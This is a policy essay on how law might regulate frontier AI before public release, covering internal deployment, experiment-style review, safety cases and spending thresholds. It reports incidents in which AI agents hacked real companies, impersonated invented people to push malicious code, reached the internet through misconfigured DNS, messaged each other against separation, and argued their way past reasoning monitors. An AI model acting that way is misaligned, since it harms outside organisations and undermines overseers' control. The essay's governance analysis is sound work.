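AISI, the UK government body that tests frontier models, deliberately allowed internet access to see what the models could do in realistic conditions. Its *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent posed as several invented people to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

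Meta and Google had similar incidents. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, quotes Meta's explanation that a "misconfiguration" during testing let a model reach the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's service. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, partly by guessing passwords, and stopped after it determined they were real. Google said no damage resulted. The same contractor, Irregular, worked on the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so an inspection of Irregular might have found the problem affecting all three.

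### Whether anyone had deployed the models

Customers did not have most of these models in the form that caused the trouble. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) conclude in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the danger arose in development and testing, before the public had any access, and that the law should regulate that process directly. They are right about where the failures occurred, but their statement that the models had not been released is too simple. Anthropic's customers were already using both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by late July, when AISI ran its tests.

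Whether AISI's tests of Mythos 5 involved a new deployment depends on how the law defines the term. If a model is deployed once any customer has it, Anthropic had already deployed Mythos 5 before the tests. If each combination of users and safeguards is a separate deployment, AISI's access was a new one, with a single user and fewer filters. AISI says nobody could buy the configurations it tested. The second definition fits the hazard better, because the missing filters were a large part of what made the tests dangerous.

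A duty that began with public release would have required nothing during any of these tests. Other duties would have done more:

| Duty | Would it have covered the tests? | What it might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before public release | No | Nothing until the release |
| Conditions on any outside access | AISI's tests, and those an outside contractor ran | Limits on the network, a stated scope, live monitoring |
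| Rules on internal use | Tests inside the company, unless the law exempted testing | The same precautions on the company's own computers |
| Existing law on hacking and negligence | Only afterwards | Punishment or compensation, if someone proved fault |

Existing law would have been hard to apply. Laws against hacking generally require a person to have acted knowingly, and nobody at these companies meant to attack a stranger. A victim could sue for negligence, but would first have to know about the break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

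The simplest duty on access would be to keep the normal safeguards on during tests. This would probably have prevented the three main Anthropic incidents, but it would have defeated the purpose of testing, because evaluators remove the filters to learn what the model can do if a user gets past them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI ran Mythos 5 without the filters that Fable 5 has.

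A better duty would require other safeguards to replace the filters. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and it now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run an unreleased model without filters. AISI can't isolate every test without making some of them unrealistic, so it is limiting which sites an agent can reach and adding monitors that can block an action as it happens.

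Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of the incidents. Monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, but some that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that model's reasoning included a persuasive argument that its surroundings were simulated. A legal duty to monitor that set no standard for how well would have been easy to meet and of little help.

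The incidents suggest that a system's behaviour depends on the model as well as the setting. Anthropic simulated a similar situation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The setting was the same, so the difference came from the models. Changing the setting also had a large effect, since Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

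Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw the opposite lesson from MacCarthy and Beier. Responding to a later disclosure that Anthropic's agents had exploited flaws in government websites, they argue that no developer can guarantee how a model will behave, so the law should limit uses and their consequences. This inference is reasonable, but such limits would cover tests only if "use" includes what a developer or its contractor does before there are any customers. Most rules on use, including the Texas bill, are about services to consumers.

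### Internal deployment

Developers also use new models for their own programming and research. A law that applies only once a model is released does not cover this internal deployment. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must extend to "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors".

A model used inside an AI company has unusual opportunities to do harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model that helps build the next model, or watches for intruders in the company's computers, but whose goals differ from its developer's. A fault in that model could spread to systems the public later uses or leave the company open to attack, and no customer would be in a position to notice.

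Some commentators want to limit how long a company can keep a more capable model to itself. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 LessWrong post, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September. The internal models scored about 5 points higher on average on the chart's capability index. Brinton would restrict companies to publicly released models for their own research, so that outsiders could see what was driving that research.

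Brinton's rule would be easy to understand, but it would give companies a reason to release models too early. For example, Anthropic would have had to either stop using Claude Mythos Preview for research or release it to the public despite its hacking abilities.

Another proposal would delay internal use without linking it to public release. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a minimum waiting period. It would work like this:

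1. During training, the developer saves a version of the weights, called a checkpoint.
2. It sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights.
3. For a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and eventually as many as 90, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
4. After the wait, they may use it for other work.

The rule would apply to a family of models once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Harmless models below a certain capability level would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already doing damage.

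Training could continue during the wait. annawang rejected a version that would have stopped it, partly because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Letting training continue makes the proposal less burdensome than it looks. With a ten-day wait, a company that filed a checkpoint every day could also start using a new one every day, always ten days behind, provided it could run that many tests in parallel.

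The fingerprint solves part of the problem of identifying weights. Changing a single number produces a different hash, so an auditor who compared hashes could detect whether a company had tested one version and used another. Deciding when a model is "substantially more capable" is harder, and the developer would make the initial judgement. annawang proposes a penalty for developers who get it wrong but does not specify its size.

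Neither proposal would have prevented the break-ins of 2026. The waiting period expressly allows safety testing, and the models involved in the break-ins were undergoing safety tests. Brinton's rule concerns research, and a model has to be tested before a company can release it. Both proposals would also need a clear line between testing and other work, since a company could describe much of its research as testing. An internal deployment rule needs precautions for the tests as well as a limit on other internal work.

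### People who ignore the rule

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the safeguards added at deployment. Fable's filters are not part of the weights it shares with Mythos, so a thief who copied those weights would not have to defeat the filters. The thief also doesn't report to a regulator or hold a licence that one could revoke. Only protecting the weights can help, and the company has to do that before it deploys anything.

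However, a rule on release can work against someone who misuses a model through the developer's own service, even without that person's cooperation, because the developer can block the request or close the account. A rule on use depends on the user obeying it. A hospital that breaks a rule on AI prescriptions risks its licence and reputation, so it will probably comply. Another Tech Policy Press article argues that the licence terms of open models mean nothing to scammers or hostile governments that already operate outside the law.

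Punishment deters some offenders. It works best when the offender expects to be caught, has something to lose and has done damage limited enough for a court to put right. A terrorist planning a mass killing may meet none of these conditions. Congress found the 1989 ban on germ weapons, a rule on conduct, insufficient and added controls on transfer and possession. The law leaves hammers alone because one person with a hammer can't kill thousands, so the comparison with hammers doesn't hold here either.

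Sexual images that AI makes of real people without their consent show how the types of rule can work together. Legislators have made it a crime to create or share them, allowed victims to sue, and required websites to take them down. But an image spreads in minutes and costs almost nothing to make, so Wang and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might also require image generators to have filters. People have found ways around the existing filters, but one that stops most attempts still helps, since the alternative is to find each image after it has spread.

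A person who ignores every rule about AI may still face other obstacles to causing the worst harms. Wang and colleagues trace a biological attack from intention to idea, genetic sequence, living organism and release. AI can help a great deal with the early steps, but the later ones still require materials, equipment and skill, which suppliers can refuse to provide. Regulators can strengthen these supply controls without knowing which model the attacker used, although they would have to watch for AI that finds ways to use unregulated materials instead.

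A cyberattack has fewer steps of this kind because the attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. The agent in AISI's most serious case failed because a volunteer read the code and did not trust it. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

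## Reviewing hazardous AI activities on the model of experiment review

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, explains that the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A duty triggered by public release would never have applied to that model. US biosecurity officials responded to a similar gap in the select agent rules by reviewing experiments. A frontier AI law could likewise impose duties that begin when a developer plans a hazardous activity.

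### Translating experiment review into AI terms

| In biology | In frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A list of named pathogens | A list of covered models, or a compute threshold that defines one |
| An experiment that may make a pathogen more harmful | A training run that may give a model a dangerous ability |
| Work with a live pathogen under weaker containment | A test with fewer safeguards or an internet connection |
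| Sending a culture to another laboratory | Giving new people or new software access to a model |
| Stopping work after an unexpectedly dangerous result | Halting a run when monitors detect dangerous behaviour |

Several proposals contain parts of this scheme. MacCarthy and Beier want the law to regulate development and testing directly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A later OpenAI proposal, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), would have companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. The proposal does not specify the thresholds.

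These proposals usually use older industries as a model. OpenAI and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) both mention aviation and nuclear power. Biology is a closer match in one respect. Virologists and AI developers often start an experiment because they don't know what it will produce, whereas an aircraft maker knows roughly what the finished aircraft will do.

### How well the comparison holds

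If reviewers decide that an experiment has produced too dangerous a virus, the laboratory can destroy the cultures and be fairly confident that none remain. Deleting a weights file gives much less assurance, because a perfect copy may exist elsewhere and the original would show no sign of it. Reviewing the work before it starts therefore matters more in AI than in biology.

Computers can keep much better records than laboratories, because a developer can save every command an agent issues, while nobody writes down every movement of a pipette. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September guidelines, lists a requirement to store agents' records from reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal deployment so that nobody can alter them. An auditor with those records could find an activity the developer had never declared, which a biology auditor who reads only the research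 proposal can't do.

A model's danger also depends more on its surroundings than a pathogen's does. A pathogen does more harm where people lack immunity or treatment, but storing it elsewhere doesn't make it more virulent. A model can become far more dangerous as soon as someone connects it to a terminal. OpenAI announced in September that its model Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra can therefore find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A list of models thus captures even less of the hazard than a list of pathogens does, which strengthens the case for reviewing activities. But an approval covers only the tools described in the plan, so the developer would need another for each major addition.

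The US biology policy relies on federal grants, but frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers. A government would therefore need a statute or conditions on something else developers want, such as public contracts. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that developers go through a voluntary federal review whose details the government has not published. A binding version does not look close. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that after OpenAI halted training in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

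AI work also changes faster than any committee can meet. The national body for risky biology has about 90 days for each review. At AISI's estimated rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that frontier models can complete would grow in three months by a factor of

2^(3 / 4.7) ≈ 1.56

A developer might also change its training tasks, tools or grading software several times a day, too often for reviewers to approve each change. They could instead approve a range of work in advance, with limits on network access, the number of agents and the abilities the model may acquire. The developer would need a new review only if it wanted to exceed those limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends doing as much of this as possible before the final training run, when it is less of a burden.

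### OpenAI's pauses and stage reviews

OpenAI halted parts of its work at least three times in 2026. The earliest halt involved a model that staff used on long, open-ended tasks, including mathematics. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitoring of this internal use revealed behaviour that existing tests had missed. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody had asked for. OpenAI withdrew the model and had restored limited access by 21 July.

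The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level came next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, explained that the company had slowed down to strengthen its safeguards. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

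The third halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. During a training task that involved search, an agent had found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through OpenAI's badly configured DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

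In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now handles a model from training to release. A model must pass a safety review, which considers its safeguards as well as the model itself, before it moves to the next stage:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
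| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Whatever customers connect to it | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI regards the move to internal deployment as a large change in risk, because a model that could previously damage only a sealed test environment can now affect the systems the company runs on. Before the move, staff test whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and they replay records of past programming work to see how it behaves. The review is quite close to a review of an activity, because it is prompted by a change in the model's access, even though the weights may stay the same.

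OpenAI has also built a central system called Control Room that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system would have saved little time in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. Jobs now also stop automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which is a more useful change.

A virologist whose experiment goes wrong must stop and notify both the university and NIH. OpenAI investigates failures even when they cause no damage. Any employee can propose making a failure public, but an internal safety group settles disagreements about whether to publish. The public learned of the September halt about five days after it began.

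### Safety cases

The document that OpenAI wants before a training run would ideally be a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as organised, defensible arguments that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The developer has to make the argument, and the reviewer looks for flaws in it. A checklist is easier to complete, but a developer can tick every box without explaining why the precautions are enough.

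*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer might make that a model is safe. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe. It may be capable of causing one, but the controls around it may be strong enough to prevent it. It may be trustworthy enough not to try. For much more powerful systems, the developer may rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned its trust.

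A developer can't use the same safety argument throughout a model's life. OpenAI can't argue that Astra is incapable of a serious cyberattack, because it has declared that Astra is capable of one. It also accepts that alignment research is not yet good enough to prevent harm on its own, so a safety case for training has to depend on controls. When staff begin using the model with company source code and an internet connection, the controls are weaker and the argument has to depend more on how the model behaves. The developer then needs evidence about its behaviour from the research stage, where the model may have behaved well only because it was confined or recognised that it was being tested.

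*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy. OpenAI now accepts this in principle but calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. The difficulty is real, since nobody can calculate whether a model will look for a badly configured DNS server in the way an aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a wing will bear. If a law required a rigorous safety case today, developers would probably produce a long document with a weak central argument. The law could still require the document, and penalise developers that left out known failures or did not try to test their main assumptions.

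### Other developers and existing law

Other developers besides OpenAI have also made commitments about work before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of developers' frameworks, describes commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before protections are ready, and to test models at set times, sometimes during training.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests whenever a model's effective training compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a run. This trigger would catch a model that became much more capable without leaving the research environment, but not an unchanged model that somebody connected to the internet. OpenAI's stage review is more likely to catch the second case, so a law would need both triggers. Anthropic has since moved closer to reviewing activities by setting conditions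 on outside partners' unfiltered tests.

The legal duties are less demanding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU. The company's risk assessments cover models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might circumvent human oversight. This duty covers activity before release, but the developer assesses its own risks and needs nobody's permission to continue. OpenAI (2026) says that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, so it could presumably drop them without any change in the law.

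### An illustrative list of AI activities of concern

The list below illustrates what an AI counterpart to the seven experiments of concern might contain. It does not come from a statute or a company's policy, and it assumes that a compute or revenue threshold has already excluded small developers.

1. Giving a model that has not completed safety testing live access to the internet or to other people's computers.
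2. Running a model with reduced safeguards on tasks that exercise a dangerous ability, such as hacking.
3. Continuing to train a model after tests show that it has acquired such an ability.
4. Using a model to train its successor, for example by writing the successor's tasks or grading its answers.
5. Letting a model operate or change the software that monitors or confines it.
6. Giving another organisation the weights, or access without the usual filters.

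The second item would have covered the July break-in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full cyber ability.

Suppose a developer wants to use a model that it released a year ago to grade the answers of a model in training. The fourth item, read literally, covers this. Developers do such things constantly, so nearly every training run would need a review. The clause on drug resistance covered ordinary tuberculosis research in the same way. A more sensible test would be how much danger the activity adds. Using the old model adds little because it has been in public use for a year and staff can check a sample of its grades. An untested model whose grades nobody checks could pass its faults to the model in training without anyone noticing. The item should cover only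 graders that are untested or unsupervised.

Suppose reviewers have approved one agent to work on a mathematical problem in an isolated environment, and the developer now wants to run 10,000. OpenAI has done something similar, using 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The weights, tools and network would all stay the same, and the number of agents isn't on the list. But agents can behave worse in a team than alone, so approval for one agent is poor evidence that 10,000 are safe. In July, OpenAI's agents used a shared file service as a message board, although the company had meant to keep them separate.

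Legislators could add a seventh item about large increases in scale, but developers would soon do something hazardous that the list still omits, because a list of activities, like a list of pathogens, covers only dangers that people have already thought of. The 2026 biology policy partly avoids this problem by defining dangerous research in terms of its possible outcomes. An AI law could likewise require review of any work with a non-trivial chance that a model will act outside the computers assigned to it. That rule would cover the 10,000 agents, but someone would have to judge how likely a model is to act that way.

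### Who decides that work needs review

Like a biologist applying for a grant, an AI developer would be the first to judge whether its work needs review, and would have a reason to decide that it doesn't. An honest mistake can keep work from being reviewed just as a dishonest answer can. A researcher describing OpenAI's September training task beforehand would probably have written, and believed, that the agents had no internet access.

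AI developers can use software to enforce a declaration, which universities can't do. Their software already controls whether a research job may use a model, so they could program it to refuse any job without a current approval, or to stop one that exceeds the approved number of agents. A regulator could require this and then test it by submitting an unapproved job. The software would still allow a job whose description was wrong, so monitoring would remain necessary.

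Vague terms cause different problems in biology and AI. The threat of a funding ban may lead cautious biologists to declare too much. An AI company that writes its own terms and applies them to itself faces no such penalty, and is more likely to interpret an unclear term in favour of going ahead. The regulator would need to give examples of what terms such as "untested" or "frontier" cover. Publishing decisions on real cases, with security details removed, would also help.

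The reviewers' own interests are harder to deal with. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. 卜 notes that the leader of a training run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews.

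These are sensible checks, but everyone with a veto works for a company that loses ground to competitors whenever it stops work. Chen (2026) writes in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI planned in July to put one executive in charge of both research and safety. A safety reviewer who reports to the person responsible for delivering new models may hesitate to block one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but it would need its own source of information to notice that the vetoes had stopped working.

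Independent assessors could review hazardous AI activities. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announces a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI chose the assessors and can end the arrangement, so the assessors have less power than an inspector with a legal right of entry.

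OpenAI supports two California bills that could make outside review less dependent on the developer's goodwill. SB 813 would create infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

An annual audit comes too late to approve a training run, but it can check whether the developer declared its hazardous work. Suppose a company decides during a year that 1,000 pieces of work need no review, and is wrong about ten of them. An auditor who examines a random quarter, the maximum share that the biology policy allows for its own audits, misses all ten with a probability of about

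(1 − 0.25)^10 ≈ 0.06

If the auditor examines only 5 per cent, the probability rises to about 0.60. Both figures depend on the auditor recognising any wrong decision in the sample and drawing the sample from complete logs, not from a list the company prepared.

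## The developer as the regulated unit

An auditor checking whether a company declared all its hazardous work has to examine the whole company, since the work may involve many models, tools and teams. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan also proposed starting regulation at the company level. A small number of large developers would owe safety duties because of the kind of company they are, and rules about particular models or uses would play a smaller part.

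### The proposal

Their sample statute defines covered research as work to develop or train advanced AI models on extensive and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of making a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and adapt or reason at least about as well as a typical person. A covered developer is any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because the aim need only be foreseeable, a company can't avoid coverage by describing its aims modestly. Because planned spending counts, the statute covers a new company before it has finished training anything.

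Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this wording as an illustration, and legislators could change the amount or count only spending on computing. They also leave open how strict the duties should be. A light version would make companies disclose how they train, test and internally use models, and how they watch for disloyal staff. A stricter one might add a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would treat companies like nuclear power plants, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances.

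The duties would cover the company's activities as a whole, which changes how disclosure works. Under a rule about models, a developer reports when it releases a new one, so somebody has to decide what counts as new. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, gives it better tools in February, trains it a little further in March and lets it reason for longer in April. The developer could say that none of the later changes produced a new model, even though the April product may be far more capable than the January model it reported on.

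Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report at regular intervals. Each report would describe the developer's tests and precautions, and any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, the developer would also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whatever the company called that decision.

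This ends the argument over what counts as a new model, but somebody still has to judge which gains are substantial. A duty to report discoveries also gives a company a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same criticism of triggers based on a model's dangerous properties. Requiring the company to list its tests helps, because readers could see if it had run none on, say, biological weapons.

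Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments, proposes a similar scheme. Covered companies would publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task that frontier models can complete would more than double between reports six months apart. Anthropic accepts that companies may need to report more often if progress speeds up. The framework would also require a separate document for each general release of a model that is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one.

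### Risks that no model contains

One argument for regulating developers is that some dangers arise outside any single model. A developer may have an algorithmic secret, such as an unpublished method for getting a more capable model out of the same chips. A foreign government that stole it could train its own powerful model without the developer's weights. A company that fails to vet new staff may hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Another might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. Danger can also come from several models working together.

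Incidents in 2026 support this premise. An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September through the company's misconfigured DNS, and the Anthropic break-ins began with a mistake in setting up a test. The models' behaviour mattered too, but nobody could have found the open connections by examining the weights.

However, this premise supports company-wide duties more than a company-based trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law could cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP and then regulate all of that developer's conduct. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep the counting problems of compute thresholds.

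The case for a spending trigger therefore depends more on their claim that companies change more slowly than models do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Most other frontier developers soon copied the approach, so the standard way to build leading models changed within months, while the companies building them stayed mostly the same. The exception was DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that was among the first to copy o1 and became a major developer by doing so.

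A high spending line would also save regulators' time, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to be scarce. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers with published safety policies, including Microsoft and Amazon but also much smaller companies such as Magic and Cohere. A $1 billion line would probably exclude some of the smaller ones, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an advantage because start-ups would have more freedom to experiment.

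### Banks and drugs

US law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, and the larger ones often face stricter rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that banks with at least $250 billion in assets get extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Regulators approve drugs, by contrast, one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how each product can become dangerous. A bank provides a continuous service, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug takes years to develop, and its maker can rarely make it riskier after shipping it.

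A model that a developer runs on its own servers is an ongoing service, like a bank's. Its safety can change after launch, because the developer can loosen a filter at any time and attackers keep finding new methods, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that no model is safe in itself and that a widely used one needs continuous monitoring. An open-weight model is more like a drug, because it leaves the developer's control for good. Unlike a drug, though, it can become more dangerous after release, because other people can retrain it.

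The comparison with banks is weakest on size. A large bank is dangerous partly because of its size, since its failure would spread losses to many people and businesses. The same is true of an AI system on which hundreds of millions of people depend, but a model from a company with 50 employees could do as much harm as one from Google by helping someone build a biological weapon. Bank supervisors can also express most risks in money and require a bank to hold enough capital to absorb the losses, while AI regulators have no such unit.

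Before the 2008 financial crisis, a great deal of risk built up in investment firms and insurers that did not have to follow the rules for banks. A law review article by Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, presents regulating entities and regulating activities as complementary ways to deal with such firms. Drug regulators also use more than one unit, since they inspect factories as well as approving drugs. The comparison with these industries therefore strongly supports adding company-wide duties to a law but gives little support for dropping rules about models. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to give those rules less weight but would not abolish them.

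### Spending, revenue and compute

A threshold based on the wrong fact about a company can miss the hazard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic measures such as the number of employees, which could miss small developers with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by head count. Revenue thresholds have a similar problem. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article critical of California's law, reports that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers.

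Four invented companies show how the measures differ:

| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on frontier AI research | Largest training run (FLOP) | Over $1bn in spending? | Over $500m in revenue? | Over 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain with a modest model | $20bn | $50m | 10^23 | No | Yes | No |
| Well-funded start-up with no product | None | $1.5bn | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
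| Leading developer with efficient methods | $10bn | $9bn | 8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small laboratory with a strong model | $80m | $400m | 3 × 10^25 | No | No | No |

Revenue is the least accurate measure in these cases, because it wrongly covers the supermarket and misses the start-up. Compute misses the leading developer. This case is realistic because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Spending classifies those three companies correctly but, like the other two measures, misses the small laboratory.

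California reduces the supermarket problem by applying its fuller duties only to developers with both a large training run and high revenue. The supermarket would face these duties only if it trained a frontier model itself, and *More on SB 53* expects such companies to license one instead. But the start-up would still escape them, and the article objects that a frontier model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it".

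Revenue does show who can afford to comply. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that a company with enough revenue can hire lawyers and pay for audits. They write for a16z, which invests in start-ups and would benefit from exempting them. But they rightly note that a threshold based on one model's training cost can miss most of the spending behind it. DeepSeek made one of its models by training Meta's open-weight Llama on reasoning examples written by a larger DeepSeek model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the model, at both companies, cost closer to $1 billion.

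That objection is much weaker against a company's total research budget, which nobody has to divide among models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work from regulators if the rules counted only end-to-end training and left out discarded branches. Counting the total budget would close that loophole. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90 per cent of a model's true cost comes before the final run. At 90 per cent, a company whose final run cost $100 million would have spent $1 billion in all.

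Research budgets still need careful definitions. If a developer spends $3 billion on chips and uses them for both research and customers, its research spending is $900 million when research takes 30 per cent of the chips' time and $1.05 billion when it takes 35 per cent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending on AI development however a company's accounts treat it, so a company could not reduce the amount counted by spreading the cost of a purchase over several years. The bill's definition doesn't explain how to divide the cost of shared chips.

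The bill combines all three measures. To count as "large", a developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A higher tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and developers in it would face assessments by licensed independent organisations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research computing alone cost about $14 billion over 2024 and 2025, well above the higher tier's spending threshold. The start-up with no product would stay out of both tiers however much it spent, because it has no revenue. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

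Anthropic's 2026 framework works better because a company can meet either a revenue test or a spending test. It would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This covers the start-up and the leading developer and leaves out the supermarket, but it still misses the small laboratory. AI revenue can be hard to separate from other revenue, such as when better AI brings a search engine more advertising, but a large company like that would probably meet the spending test anyway.

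The choice of amounts is fairly arbitrary. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave a revenue threshold of about $100 million as an example, a fifth of the figure Anthropic recommended a year later. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would apply to organisations that had spent at least $100 million over the previous year and at least $5 million on one model. The yearly figure is a tenth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's and would cover many more companies.

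Spending is also a better measure than revenue because it is known earlier. A developer knows its research budget before training starts, but may earn no revenue from a model until long after the model has become dangerous.

### Splitting a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect existing legal doctrines to stop a developer from escaping a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", holding a company's owners responsible when they have abused its separate legal status. A bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat several businesses as one employer if they are sufficiently integrated, and banking law has tests for whether companies are under common control.

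Common control is the most useful of these for AI safety. Courts usually pierce the corporate veil or pool debts after a loss, but a safety duty has to apply before the harm. A statute can use common control from the start by adding up the spending of affiliated companies. Three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million would then count as one developer that spent $1.2 billion.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), created by Senate Bill 53, defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is under its control or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly". Each part of the FRONTIER Act's definition instead refers to control through an intermediary. Read literally, that definition might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the simplest kind of split. Congress could fix this with a few words.

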